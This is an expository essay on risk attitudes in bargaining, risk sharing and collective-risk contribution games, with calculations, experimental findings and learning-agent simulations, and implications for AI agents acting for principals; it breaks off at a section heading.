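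Who loses depends on the fixed payment. If the agents divide their imagined gain about equally, Ben pays Ana about 22.1. She ends up about 1.0 worse off than with an equal split, because the payment is too low for the average profit she gave up. Ben ends up about 0.2 worse off, because the extra profit doesn't make up for the added risk, which he minds more than his agent does. Both agents would still record the trade as a success.

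Uniform agents do similar damage when the principals really differ, as the table shows.

| Principals' tolerances (Ana, Ben) | Agents' tolerances | Ana's share | True cost to the principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 50% | 5 |
| 20, 20 | 10, 30 | 25% | 6.25 |
| 10, 30 | 10, 30 | 25% | 5 |
| 10, 30 | 20, 20 | 50% | 6.67 |

Mirrored attitudes give the lowest cost in both cases. The extra cost of any other division grows with the square of its distance from the best one, so small errors do little harm. If two principals each had a tolerance of 20 and their agents had tolerances of 18 and 22, the total cost would rise by only 0.05. A designer can therefore measure people's attitudes imprecisely and still capture most of the gain from sharing. However, invented differences large enough to change the division of risk substantially would also raise the cost substantially.

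Assigned attitudes can also lead agents to accept ventures that their principals would refuse. Suppose the agents have tolerances of 13.3 and 40, the pair that beat the uniform pair earlier, and their principals both have 20. A stall offers an average profit of 4 with a variance of 400. The agents put the cost of its risk at 3.75, so they accept. The risk actually costs their principals 6.25, so together they lose 2.25. They would have lost even with equal shares.

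Smith studied the equivalent problem in companies, where managers choose among gambles for shareholders. Smith assumed that a company should never prefer a gamble when no shareholder wants it and at least one objects. The company's risk tolerance must then lie between the lowest and highest that its shareholders want it to have. If Ana and Ben each own half of the stall, both want it to have a tolerance of 40, so that is the only value allowed. Their agents act with a combined tolerance of 53.3, which is too high.

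This also changes the advice on strategic delegation. When the prize was certain, both principals had a reason to send risk-neutral agents, and their even split did no harm. But risk-neutral agents place no cost on risk, so they have no reason to divide an uncertain prize evenly. They might give Ana a fixed payment of 50 and leave Ben with all the risk. At a risk tolerance of 20, that would cost him 10, double the pair's combined cost with equal shares.

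### Who gets the gain

Even when the differences in risk attitude are real, the party who needs insurance may get it on poor terms. Baqaee and Watt (2010), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, apply Nash's solution to a total whose size the parties learn only after they agree. If one party is risk-neutral and the other risk-averse, the risk-averse party receives a fixed amount and the neutral party takes the rest. The more risk-averse the insured party is, the smaller the fixed amount.

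For example, suppose the total will be 50 or 150 with equal chances, and both parties get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana has an exponent of 0.5 on the power scale. If Ben has the same exponent, they split the total equally whatever its size, and each half has a certainty equivalent of about 46.7. If Ben is risk-neutral instead, Ana gets a fixed 33.3 and Ben keeps the rest, which averages 66.7. The total certainty equivalent rises from about 93.3 to 100, so a score for the pair as a whole would improve even though Ana is 13.4 worse off.

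Ben's own interest in having a cautious partner is less clear. *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, separates two effects of a partner's becoming more cautious. She bargains less forcefully, which helps Ben, but the pair can carry less risk, which may leave less to divide. Suppose Ben's tolerance is 20, Ana's falls from 20 to 10, and neither gets anything if talks fail. The cost of a risk with a variance of 400 rises from 5 to 6.67. If the average profit is 100, the rise hardly matters, and Ben's certainty equivalent under Nash's solution increases from 47.5 to about 58. If the average profit is only 8, the rise leaves much less to divide, and his certainty equivalent falls from 1.5 to about 0.7.

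Baqaee and Watt conjectured that greater caution also lowers a party's average share when both parties are risk-averse, but could not prove it.

Differences in belief also affect the efficient division of risk. In *Ralph's heterogeneous partnership* (2017), a teaching example based on Wilson's work, Alice has a risk tolerance of 125 and Ralph has 500. If they held the same beliefs, she would take 20% of the risk. But she expects an average return of 50 on each unit invested and he expects 60, so her efficient share is about 17%. Someone who inferred risk attitudes from the shares alone would put her tolerance at about 104 instead of 125.

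### Who pairs with whom

So far each agent has had only one possible partner. If agents can choose, a cautious one can look for a bold partner that offers better terms. Suppose four agents have risk tolerances of 10, 10, 30 and 30, and each pair will face a risk with a variance of 400. If the two cautious agents pair up and the two bold agents pair up, the cautious pair bears a total cost of 10 and the bold pair bears 3.33. If each cautious agent pairs with a bold one instead, each pair bears 5, so the total for all four falls from 13.33 to 10.

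Pairs of people with the same risk attitude would also break up on their own. In those pairs, each cautious person bears a cost of 5 and each bold person bears 1.67, so one of each bears a total of 6.67. If those two paired up instead, they would bear a total of only 5, so some fixed payment between them would make both better off.

Sam Schulhofer-Wohl derived this pairing of opposites in 2006 for utility functions that make a pair's total certainty equivalent independent of how the two divide it. Exponential functions have this property, but power functions have it only if both people have the same exponent, which would exclude the mixed pairs that matter here. *Matching to share risk* (Chiappori and Reny, 2016) removed this restriction. It considers two populations, each ranked by risk aversion, whose members pair up across populations to pool their incomes. In any stable arrangement, where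 no two people would leave it for each other, the most risk-averse matched member of one population pairs with the least risk-averse matched member of the other, the second most with the second least, and so on. This happens because a more cautious person wants more insurance, and a bolder partner charges less for it.

Their proof assumes that partners can make binding agreements before they know their incomes, and that incomes in one population are independent of incomes in the other. It also assumes that everyone in a population has an equally risky income, so nobody is a more attractive partner because of a safer job. The same pairing emerges within a single population if its size is even. If the two populations differ in size, the people left without a partner may be the most cautious, the boldest or somewhere in between, depending on their exact preferences.

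People don't always pair this way. *Risk Pooling, Risk Preferences, and Social Networks* (Attanasio, Barr and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 2,512 people in 70 Colombian municipalities. Each participant first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 3,000 pesos to a coin toss worth 6,000 on average. This choice measured their risk attitude. Before a second round of gambles, participants had at least an hour to form groups that would split their winnings equally. After seeing their own result, they could secretly leave the group and keep what they had won.

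About 86% joined a group. Close friends and relatives were much more likely to join the same group than people who didn't know each other well, especially if they had chosen similar gambles in the first round. A typical difference in their choices made them about a tenth less likely to group together. Among people who knew each other less well, having similar risk attitudes had no detectable effect.

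These results don't refute the theory, because the rules prevented the trade it depends on. Everyone in a group received an equal share, so a bold member couldn't be paid to take more of the risk. But participants could choose how much risk to bring to the group, and a cautious member had to share the outcome of a bold member's gamble. Attanasio and colleagues note that extra payments between friends might have reversed the pattern, but found no evidence that participants made any.

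Wang (2014) models both patterns together in *Risk Sorting, Portfolio Choice, and Endogenous Informal Insurance*. People with opposite risk attitudes pair up when they face a given risk and can divide it freely, while people with similar attitudes pair up when the division is fixed but they can choose the risk. As evidence for the first pattern, Wang cites a 2002 study by Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini of landlords and tenant farmers in medieval Tuscany, who could negotiate their shares but not choose their crops. When partners can choose both the risk and the division, the pairing depends on the available ventures. Opposites pair up if the standard deviation of profit rises faster than the average as ventures become more ambitious, and similar people pair up if it rises more slowly.

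A market designer could therefore break up useful partnerships by reducing risk. In Wang's hypothetical example, a government limits swings in crop prices, which reduces risk most for the most profitable crops. Bold farmers, who had been insuring cautious ones, now prefer to join other bold farmers and grow those crops. The most cautious farmers have to pair with one another and can end up worse off, even though every crop is less risky. Had everyone kept their old partners, all the farmers would have gained.

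For AI agents, the marketplace's rules may matter as much as the mix of risk attitudes. If a platform splits every joint cost equally, a mixed pair cannot use the unequal split that would be cheaper for them, and cautious and bold agents will disagree about which ventures to accept. Real differences in risk attitude between principals become useful if the platform allows unequal shares and fixed payments.

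### When risk sharing fails

All of these gains depend on people paying what they promised once they know the outcome, when the lucky partner has a reason to leave. In the Colombian experiment, 8% of participants withdrew from their groups, most of them after winning. Nobody withdrew from pairs of close friends or relatives, but one person withdrew in 11% of unfamiliar pairs, and both did in another 1%. *Consumption Risk-Sharing in Social Networks* (Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl, 2010) models relationships as collateral, because someone who refuses to pay can lose a valued connection. Software agents that meet once have no such relationship to lose, so they would need an enforceable contract or a deposit held by someone else.

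The form of the contract matters too. With exponential utility and shared beliefs, the best possible contract is a percentage of the profit plus a fixed payment, but this isn't true for every utility function. Jensen's *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules* examines two investors who must pool their money and divide the proceeds using this kind of contract. If their risk attitudes differ widely, the restrictions on what they hold and how they share it can cause significant losses.

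Pooling also works less well when everyone suffers the same shock. Suppose Ana and Ben, both with a tolerance of 20, each own a business whose profit has a variance of 400. Alone, they bear a total cost of 20. If the two profits are independent, pooling them and taking half each cuts this to 10, because one business often does well when the other does badly. If the same weather determines both profits, pooling saves nothing. A difference in tolerance would still help. If Ana's tolerance were 10 and Ben's 30, shifting most of the common risk to Ben would lower the total cost from 26.7 to 20. But this works only while Ben can pay, and a flood that wipes out both businesses would leave him unable to compensate Ana, however much risk he tolerates.

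Parties who know each other well and face separate risks may still not share them. In *Insurance in Extended Family Networks*, Attanasio, Meghir and Mommaerts estimated that extended families in the United States could insure more than 60% of the shocks to their members' household incomes, but found little evidence that families did so.

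## How does risk attitude change what a player gives to a common pool?

How caution affects a player's contribution depends on whether giving makes the player's own result more certain or less. When one flood would ruin everyone at once, sharing the loss helps little, so the group may have to pay for a barrier beforehand. Caution can be a reason to give more, to avoid the flood, or to hold money back, because the contribution may achieve nothing.

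### Insurance or gamble

Suppose a group in the collective-risk game is 20 units short of its target of 120, and one player still has all of his 40. If he pays the missing 20, he keeps the other 20 for certain. If he refuses, he keeps either 40 or nothing. Paying works like insurance, so it appeals more to a cautious player.

Now suppose that reaching 120 earns everyone a bonus of 40 instead of averting a loss, and nobody gets a refund if the pool falls short. A player who gives 20 ends with 60 if the others do their part and 20 if they don't. If he gives nothing, the group fails and he keeps 40 for certain. A risk-neutral player gives if he thinks the others are at least 50% likely to do their part. A risk-averse player with an exponent of 0.5 needs about 57%, and a risk-seeking player with an exponent of 2 needs only 37.5%. The gift and the target are the same as before, but now the risk-seeking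 player gives more readily. An uncertain return on the pool has the same effect, because giving then means trading a certain amount for an uncertain one.

Paying to prevent a loss can itself be a gamble. Suppose a player's share of a barrier costs 5, and without the barrier there is a 50% chance of a flood that takes 30 of each player's 40. If he pays and the others don't, a flood leaves him with 5 instead of the 10 he would have had if he had paid nothing. A risk-neutral player pays if he is at least 33% confident that his share will complete the barrier, and a risk-averse player with an exponent of 0.5 needs about 36%. In the collective-risk game, paying can't leave a player worse off after a flood, because the flood takes everything he has kept.

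In theories of climate agreements, uncertainty can either lower or raise what countries contribute. *Providing global public goods under uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) models countries that contribute directly to a public good, and finds that uncertainty tends to lower the efforts of those that sign an agreement. In *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?* (Bramoullé and Treich, 2005), countries instead choose how much to pollute without knowing how bad the damage will be. They always emit less than they would under certainty, because cutting emissions reduces their risk.

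Bramoullé and Treich conclude that institutions for sharing risk should generally not come before an agreement on the common problem. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to gain from risk sharing between agents, because agents that have already insured one another have less reason to pay for the barrier.

In the linear public-goods game described earlier, a selfish player loses two thirds of every unit he gives, whatever the others do, so he has no reason to contribute, however cautious or bold he is. Risk attitude can matter only if he also cares about something else, such as matching what others give, or if his contribution can influence what they do next.

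### The most a player will give

In the collective-risk game, it is possible to calculate how much a player with the utility function x^a will give when his gift decides whether the group succeeds. If he gives g, he keeps 40 − g for certain. If he gives nothing, he keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. He is willing to give as long as

(40 − g)^a ≥ (1 − p) × 40^a, and therefore g ≤ 40 × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/a)).

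The right-hand side of the second inequality is the player's limit, which is 40p for a risk-neutral player. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, a study of language models playing this game, that risk-neutral players have only two kinds of equilibrium when p is below 1. Either nobody gives anything, or the contributions add up to exactly 120 and nobody gives more than 40p.

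Their argument also works for other exponents if each player's own limit replaces 40p. In a group that misses the target, any contributor would do better to give nothing. In a group that overshoots, someone could give less and the group would still reach the target. If the total is exactly 120, any cut makes the group fail, so a player who cuts at all should give nothing, and the formula shows when giving nothing is worse for him than contributing.

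An equal share of 20 is within a player's limit when p is at least 1 − 0.5^a. This threshold is 50% for a risk-neutral player, 29% for a cautious player with an exponent of 0.5, and 75% for a bold player with an exponent of 2. A group of cautious players can therefore sustain equal contributions against smaller risks than a group of bold players can.

### A mixed group facing a 40% risk

When p is 40%, the limit is 16 for a risk-neutral player and 25.6 for a cautious player with an exponent of 0.5. Gifts come in steps of two, so the cautious player can give up to 24. Three cautious players giving 24 each and three neutral players giving 16 each raise exactly 120. Six neutral players can raise at most 96. Six players with an exponent of 0.75, the average of the mixed group, have a limit of about 19.8 each, or 118.5 in total, just short of 120.

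The mixed group can give more than a group whose members all have the average risk attitude, because caution raises a player's limit more than boldness lowers it. Reducing the exponent from 0.75 to 0.5 raises the limit by 5.8, while increasing it from 0.75 to 1 lowers the limit by only 3.8.

However, this advantage depends on which average we use. The formula contains 1/a, which is 2 for the cautious players and 1 for the neutral ones. Their average is 1.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67. Six players with that exponent could give slightly more than the mixed group. When we compare groups with the same average 1/a, mixing always lowers the total.

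| Group at a 40% risk | Sum of the players' limits | Can it sustain 120? |
|---|---|---|
| Six with a = 1 | 96 | no |
| Six with a = 0.75 | 118.5 | no |
| Three with a = 0.5, three with a = 1 | 124.8 | yes |
| Six with a = 0.67 | 128.5 | yes |
| Six with a = 0.5 | 153.6 | yes |

The mixed group also fails the stricter test of beating the best uniform group. Six players with an exponent of 0.5 can reach the target by giving 20 each, and if one gives a little less, the others can make up the difference. The mixed group can reach the target only if every player gives the most they are willing to.

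Even when we average the exponents, mixing risk attitudes stops helping if all the exponents are below −½ × ln(1 − p), because a bold player's limit then falls by more than a cautious player's rises. This boundary is about 0.26 when p is 40% and 1.15 when p is 90%, so most people fall below it at the higher risk. The reversal doesn't affect whether a group of six can reach a target of 120. At any risk, a player exactly at the boundary is willing to give up to 34.6 of his 40, and players below it are willing to give more, so six of them could reach any target up to about 207 whether they were mixed or alike.

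### Who gains from reaching the target

In the mixed group, the cautious players give more, so they keep 16 each while the neutral players keep 24 each. If nobody gave anything, everyone would have a 60% chance of keeping 40. That gamble is worth 14.4 to a cautious player and 24 to a neutral one. Reaching the target therefore leaves each cautious player 1.6 better off and the neutral players no better off. The group's expected money falls from 144 to 120.

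A designer who assigns cautious attitudes to agents can leave their principals worse off. Suppose all six principals are risk-neutral, but three of them have agents with an exponent of 0.5. The group reaches its target, so mixing would look good if judged by success rate. But those three principals each end up 8 worse off on average than if nobody had given anything, and the other three are no better off.

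If all six principals have an exponent of 0.5 and their agents share it, everyone can give 20 and gain 5.6 compared with giving nothing. But one principal could send a risk-neutral agent instead. If the other agents can see that it will never give more than 16, they may cover the difference, and its principal keeps 24 instead of 20. Up to three principals can do this. If a fourth does, the agents can raise at most 112, given that contributions come in steps of two. That is too little to build the barrier, so every principal is left with a gamble worth 14.4.

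Principals had a similar reason to send bold agents when bargaining over a prize that was certain. In that case the agents' boldness cancelled out and restored an even split, but here it can destroy an agreement that all the principals wanted.

### Why groups fail when they could succeed

A player's limit is the most he would give if his contribution decided the outcome, but he usually can't be sure it will. Everyone giving nothing is still an equilibrium in all of these groups, so a player needs some confidence that the others will contribute before he gives 20.

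Suppose he believes that the group will succeed with probability q if he gives his 20, and will certainly fail if he gives nothing. He gives if q is at least (1 − p)(2^a − 1)/p. When p is 50%, a risk-neutral player gives only if he is certain of success, but a player with an exponent of 0.5 needs only 41% confidence. Cautious players therefore also need less trust in the others to give in this game, the opposite of the effect when the pool pays a bonus.

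In 2008 Manfred Milinski and his colleagues ran the game with 30 groups of six students, ten at each level of risk. The table compares their results with the calculation.

| Chance of loss | Limit if a = 1 | Limit if a = 0.5 | Confidence needed to give 20 (a = 1, a = 0.5) | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 39.6 | 11%, 5% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 100%, 41% | 1 of 10 |
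| 10% | 4 | 7.6 | neither would give 20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups reached the target more often when the risk was higher, as the calculation predicts. At 50% risk, typical risk-averse people could have sustained the target, but only one group reached it, which is less surprising given how much confidence they needed. At 90%, almost any confidence should have been enough, but half the groups still failed.

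One possible reason is that players hoped someone else would make up the difference. Suppose that in the last round a player has 22 left and can give 2 more. He thinks the group will succeed if he gives and might succeed even if he doesn't. At a 90% risk, a neutral player keeps the 2 if he sees less than about a 10% chance that his contribution will decide the outcome. A cautious player with an exponent of 0.5 keeps it only if he puts that chance below about 5%. Small doubts about being needed can therefore make a group fail even when all its members are willing to give, though cautious players are less likely to hold back.

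In later experiments at the same 90% risk, groups reached the target more often. Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the game without the climate story. Eight of the 12 groups that knew when the game would end reached the target, and the other four came very close. In the experiment by Vicens and colleagues, where the money raised went to planting trees, every group succeeded.

The pace of giving also differed. Milinski's groups were behind the required 12 per round for most of the game, and the successful ones caught up in the last rounds. The groups in the later experiment gave more than 12 per round from the start and stopped once they reached the target. Greater knowledge of climate change doesn't explain the improvement, because 91% of the participants failed basic questions about it.

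Differences in risk attitude don't easily explain it either. At a 90% risk, even a player with an exponent of 2 would give up to about 27, so nearly everyone in all three experiments should have been willing to give a fair share. Expectations are a more likely cause, though the evidence for them is mixed. About a third of the participants in the study by Vicens and colleagues expected to reach the goal, but they gave no more on average than the others.

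Players in that study also behaved differently under identical conditions. Among those who all started with 40, a clustering algorithm placed 61% in a group that gave more than the fair share. The other 39% gave roughly the fair share at first and then less as the target approached. The experimenters didn't measure risk attitudes, so the difference might come from caution, generosity or beliefs about the other players.

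### Gifts already made and targets nobody knows

Playing over ten rounds changes what players are willing to give, because they can't recover money they have already paid in. At a 40% risk, a neutral player would not plan to give more than 16. If all six players have given 16 each, the group is still 24 short of its target. Each player has 24 left, but would keep only 14.4 on average if the group missed the target. If each gives another 4, they all keep 20 for certain. The limits therefore describe what players would agree to give at the start, and a group that gets close to the target may be willing to give more.

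The calculation also assumes that everyone knows the target. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, an experimental paper published in 2012, reports that fear of crossing a known threshold made collective action virtually certain. Uncertainty about how much damage would follow didn't change this, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold lay.

A variation on the collective-risk game shows why. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 240, and missing it brings a 90% risk of losing everything. One more unit in the pool then raises the chance of success by only 1 in 240. If all six players are neutral and behave alike, the equilibrium gift is about 2 each. If they all have an exponent of 0.5, it is about 7. With a known target of 120, the middle of that range, either group could sustain 20 each. Caution still raises giving, but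 far less than knowing the target does. (In simulations by Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, the risk likewise falls gradually as contributions rise, and a sharper drop near the target usually helps cooperation unless the target is very high.)

### Do cautious people give more or less?

Several experiments have measured people's risk attitudes before or after a public-goods game. Their results conflict on whether caution raises or lowers giving, partly because the games differ in what a player risks by giving.

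In *The role of beliefs, trust, and risk in contributions* (2011), Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues studied 144 students in Munich and analysed the 132 who made consistent choices in Holt and Laury's list of lotteries. Each student had 20 points and belonged to a group of four. Every point a player gave returned 0.4 points to each member, including the giver, so the giver lost 0.6 points whatever the others did. The players chose how much to give at the same time and played only once.

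Students gave 6.8 points on average. For each additional safe lottery a student chose, the estimated gift rose by between 0.1 and 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who gave nothing however much the others gave were no bolder than people who matched the others' gifts. They chose an average of 6.27 safe lotteries, compared with 6.30 for the matchers. Students' expectations of what the others would give mattered far more, with gifts rising by about 1.1 points for each extra point expected.

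This result fits the game's payoffs. A player knows exactly how much he loses on each point he gives, so caution gives a selfish player no reason to change his gift. Caution might still lead someone who wants to match the others to give less, for fear of giving more than they do. To test this, Kocher and colleagues asked students how much they would give for each possible average gift by the others, then compared those answers with what the students gave without knowing the others' choices. If fear of being exploited mattered, students who liked to match others should have given less when they had to guess, but they gave slightly more.

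*Inequity and Risk Aversion in Sequential Public Good Games* (Teyssier, 2010) found a clearer effect in a game where giving is a gamble. In the experiment, 118 students in Lyon played in pairs with 10 points each. The first player chose how much to give. The second saw that choice and could either match it or give nothing. Each point in the pool returned 0.8 points to each player, so the first player gained 0.6 per point given if the second matched it and lost 0.2 if not.

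First movers gave 6 points on average, and about 1 point less for each additional safe lottery they chose. Risk aversion had no significant effect on how much second movers gave, and they already knew the first mover's choice. This is consistent with caution mattering only when the other player's choice is uncertain.

The effect is surprisingly large, though. A risk-neutral first mover should prefer giving all 10 points to giving nothing if the chance of a match is above 25%. For a cautious player with an exponent of 0.5, the threshold is about 29%. Caution should therefore change that choice only for players who put the chance between those two figures. The lottery choices may also have reflected something else, such as a general reluctance to depend on a stranger. The statistical model that produced the estimate was not significant as a whole until Teyssier added players' beliefs about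 what the other person would give.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. If the effect in Munich were as large as in Lyon, it would be 2 points out of 20 per additional safe lottery, which is well outside the range consistent with the Munich data. The difference between the games is a better explanation, because only players in Lyon could use a gift to persuade the other player to give.

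Kocher and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Gary Charness and Marie Claire Villeval with the opposite result. In it, people who invested more in a risky asset gave less to the public good.

| Experiment | What a gift does for the giver | People analysed | Change in giving for one step more caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues | costs 0.6 per point for certain | 132 | +0.1 to +0.2 of 20, not significant |
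| Teyssier, first movers | gains 0.6 or loses 0.2 per point | 118 | about −1 of 10 |
| Vesely and Wengström | costs half its value on average | 136 | −0.3 of 20, not significant at the 5% level |

The last row comes from Vesely and Wengström's *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* (2025). They recruited 160 people in Vienna and measured caution differently, by having each person choose among eight lotteries. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. In one version, a player's tokens, both kept and given, had a 25% chance of paying four times as much as usual and otherwise paid nothing. Each player had a separate draw.

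In that version, giving is a kind of mutual insurance. If everyone keeps everything, each player has a 75% chance of earning nothing in a round. If everyone gives everything, that chance falls to about 32%, because one lucky player's gift pays all four. But a player's own gift pays only when keeping those tokens would also have paid, so it lowers only the other players' risk of earning nothing. He benefits from the insurance only if they give too.

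People gave about 3 tokens more per round in this version than in a game without risk. But they gave almost as much when a single draw decided everyone's luck, so players couldn't insure each other. The desire to share risk therefore can't explain most of the increase. Where mutual insurance was possible, cautious people didn't give more, and the relationship between risk attitude and giving was close to zero.

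### Where the risk falls

Other experiments change the risk itself instead of comparing cautious people with bold ones. *Experimental Analysis of Risk and Uncertainty in Provisioning Private and Public Goods* (Gangadharan and Nemes, 2009) kept average payoffs the same and varied which investment was uncertain. When the public good was uncertain, contributions dropped significantly. When the private investment was uncertain, people moved their money towards the public good, even though they couldn't be sure what the other players would do.

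*On the Impact of Risky Private and Public Returns* (2019) separates what an investment earns for the investor from what it earns for others. People invested less when both returns were risky and were either independent or likely to rise and fall together. Investment was more stable when one return tended to be high while the other was low, which limits the worst outcome. People responded especially to risk in the return to others.

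People therefore generally move away from the riskier option, as the distinction between insurance and gambling predicts. But their lottery choices are poor predictors of who will give more. Kocher and colleagues suggest that risk from other people's decisions is fundamentally different from the risk of a lottery. Someone might happily bet on a coin toss but hate to rely on a stranger, and Holt and Laury's list would measure only their attitude to the bet. A software agent with a single exponent treats both risks alike, so an exponent based on its principal's lottery choices could misrepresent how that person would behave in a group.

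### The experiment still to be done

These studies compare what cautious and bold people give, but none directly tests whether mixed groups do better. A group's success also depends on how its members respond to one another. To study bargaining, Roth and his colleagues paired more cautious people with less cautious ones. No published experiment appears to have measured people's risk attitudes and then formed mixed and uniform groups for a public-goods or collective-risk game. Experimenters have sorted players by how cooperative they are, but a cooperative player can be cautious or bold.

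Existing data could provide a first, weak test of whether a group's mix of risk attitudes affects how much its members contribute. Vesely and Wengström measured the risk attitudes of people in 40 randomly formed groups, some of which must have been more mixed than others by chance. They analyzed only how each person's attitude relates to what that person contributes. Comparing the groups could reveal only a large effect, because the 40 groups were spread over three versions of the game.

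A proper test could use the collective-risk game with a 40% chance of loss, and Holt and Laury's list to select risk-neutral players and cautious players with exponents near 0.5. If the calculation is right, groups of six neutral players should fail, groups of six cautious players should be able to succeed, and groups with three of each should be able to succeed only if everyone gives as much as they are willing to. Many mixed groups would probably fail because they would have so little room for error. The experimenters would also need to ask players what they expect the others to give, since expectations have predicted giving better than caution has.

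## Do learning agents reach a common target more often when they judge or bear risk differently?

The calculations for the collective-risk game were based on players who can work out when a contribution is worth making, but many software agents learn by trial and error instead. In simulations of such agents, groups whose members face or perceive very different risks reach the target less often than groups whose members are alike. This is partly because of the differences themselves and partly because of the way the agents learn.

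### The game and the learning rule

Most of the evidence comes from three studies of one game. Merhej and colleagues, in the simulations discussed earlier, compared what agents learn with what would serve them best. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that actually face different risks. *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that misjudge a risk they all share.

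The game is a simpler version of the shopkeepers' problem. A computer repeatedly picks six agents at random from a population of 200. Each agent contributes 10% of its wealth or nothing. If at least three contribute, the group reaches its target and nobody loses anything more. If fewer do, each agent may lose 70% of what it has left. Half the agents learn with a risk of r + d and half with a risk of r − d, so the average stays at r.

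The agents learn by a rule that Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995 to describe how people behave in repeated games. Each agent stores two numbers, called propensities, one for contributing and one for keeping its money. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent converts its propensities into probabilities. If they are equal, it contributes half the time. If the propensity to contribute is higher by 1, it contributes 73% of the time.
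2. All six agents act, and the computer checks whether three or more contributed. If not, it decides by chance who suffers the disaster.
3. Each agent receives a payoff equal to the change in the logarithm of its wealth. Contributing costs 0.105, a disaster costs 1.204, and keeping everything without a disaster costs nothing.
4. Both propensities shrink by 0.1% towards zero, so old results gradually fade. The agent then adds its payoff to the propensity for the action it took.

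Each agent plays at least 30,000 rounds. It observes only its own actions and payoffs, and has no information that the other five agents are learning too.

### Small differences and large ones

A small difference in perceived risk hardly matters unless the average risk is also small. With d at 0.1, the Merhej study of perception found no significant change in success, contributions or remaining wealth when the average risk was 30% or more. When the average was 10%, the half of the agents that saw a 20% risk contributed about 45% of the time, the half that saw no risk contributed about 3% of the time, and fewer groups reached the target.

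Larger differences (higher d) also reduced success in all three studies at a higher average risk of 50%. Total contributions fell because the low-risk half cut its contributions by more than the high-risk half raised its own. In the most extreme case, half the agents were certain to suffer a disaster if their group failed, and the other half were safe. Merhej and colleagues found that only 27% of groups then reached the target, compared with about 80% when everyone faced a 50% risk.

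The learning rule explains why the two halves respond so unequally. Payoffs are never positive, so an agent's propensity for an action reflects how much that action has recently cost it in total. If contributing has cost more, the agent keeps its money more often, and those losses then build up instead. It settles where the two totals are about equal. Its chance of contributing is therefore

average loss when keeping / (average loss when keeping + average loss when contributing).

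If every agent's risk is 50%, this formula gives a contribution rate of 57%. If one agent's risk then fell to 10% while the others behaved as before, its rate would fall to 28%. If its risk instead rose to 90%, its rate would rise only to 64%, because contributors also lose when the group fails, so a higher risk lowers the expected payoff from contributing as well as from not contributing.

### Why learners miss an equilibrium that exists on paper

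A player who understood the game would compare the average loss from each action and choose the action with the smaller one. The learning rule balances total losses instead, so agents contribute too rarely when contributing is the better choice and too often when it isn't. The table compares the formula with the simulations and with the best equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour. Percentages before the semicolon are contribution rates, and those after it are the share of groups that succeed.

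| Risk seen by each half | Learners, calculated | Learners, simulated | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 57%; 77% | about 60%; 80% | 66%; 89% |
| 0% and 100% | 3% and 58%; 27% | almost none and 58%; 27% | 0% and 100%; 66% |
| 0% and 20% | 3% and 45%; 16% | 3% and about 45% | nobody contributes; 0% |

In the best equilibrium of the extreme case, every high-risk agent contributes and every safe agent keeps its money. About two thirds of groups contain at least three high-risk agents, so they would succeed. The difference in risk therefore lowers success by 23 percentage points even among players who respond perfectly, and by 53 points among the learners.

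The payoffs that Merhej and colleagues list imply that a high-risk agent in this case would keep about 55% of its wealth on average by always contributing, compared with about 40% if it never did. This conflicts with their report that an agent changing its strategy alone would always have done best to contribute nothing. The earlier Merhej study treats each half of the population as a single player, and similarly finds that high-risk learners contribute less than their half would in its own interest.

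One advantage of the learning rule is that no simulated population settled into the equilibrium in which nobody contributes, even when the agents started out preferring to keep their money. But continuing to contribute is wasteful when the risk is low. In the last row of the table, agents that see a 20% risk contribute almost half the time, although five in six groups still fail.

Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change a rational player's choices, but it would change what these agents learn, because their learning rule depends on which payoffs count as losses. The percentages therefore depend on this rule as much as on the game. The direction of the effect is better supported, since success also falls in the best equilibrium.

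### Bearing a risk and misjudging it

To simulate differences in risk perception, Merhej and colleagues trained half the agents at a risk above the true level and half at a risk below it. They then measured how well all the agents did at the true level.

When the agents' actual risks differ as much as possible, the safe agents keep all their wealth and the high-risk agents keep 49% on average. If the same agents only misjudged their risk and everyone actually faced a 50% risk, both halves would keep a little over 70%, according to the formula. The agents that underestimate the risk contribute less but suffer slightly more disasters, and the two effects on their wealth nearly cancel out. Both halves also ended with similar wealth in the perception simulations.

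That changes when agents mostly meet others who share their beliefs. In a random group of six, the chance that all six underestimate the risk is below 2%. Merhej and colleagues gradually made agents with similar perceptions more likely to play together. Contribution rates hardly changed, but success rates diverged, and agents with a high perception of risk became richer than those with a low one. With complete sorting and the largest difference in perception, the formula predicts that about 86% of the groups with a high perception of risk would succeed and almost none of the others. A platform that matched agents by similarity would leave those that underestimate the risk without anyone to make up for their mistake.

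A higher success rate also doesn't always mean more total wealth. As the average risk rises, groups reach the target more often, but the population ends up poorer because the extra contributions don't make up for the greater danger when a group fails. When agents faced real differences in risk, Merhej and colleagues found that total wealth stayed roughly constant up to d = 0.4, even though groups succeeded less often. The low-risk agents contributed less and risked less if their group failed, which offset the other agents' losses. Total wealth clearly dropped only at d = 0.5. When the differences came from agents misjudging the risk, total wealth fell as the differences grew.

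Merhej and colleagues raise the possibility that, if agents contribute too little, a designer could lead all of them to overestimate the risk. If the true risk is 50% but every agent learns as if disaster were certain, then by the formula success rises from 77% to 86% and average remaining wealth from about 87% to 89%. This small gain doesn't require the agents to differ from one another, but it does require misleading them about the danger their principals face.

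### Paying the agents that have nothing to lose

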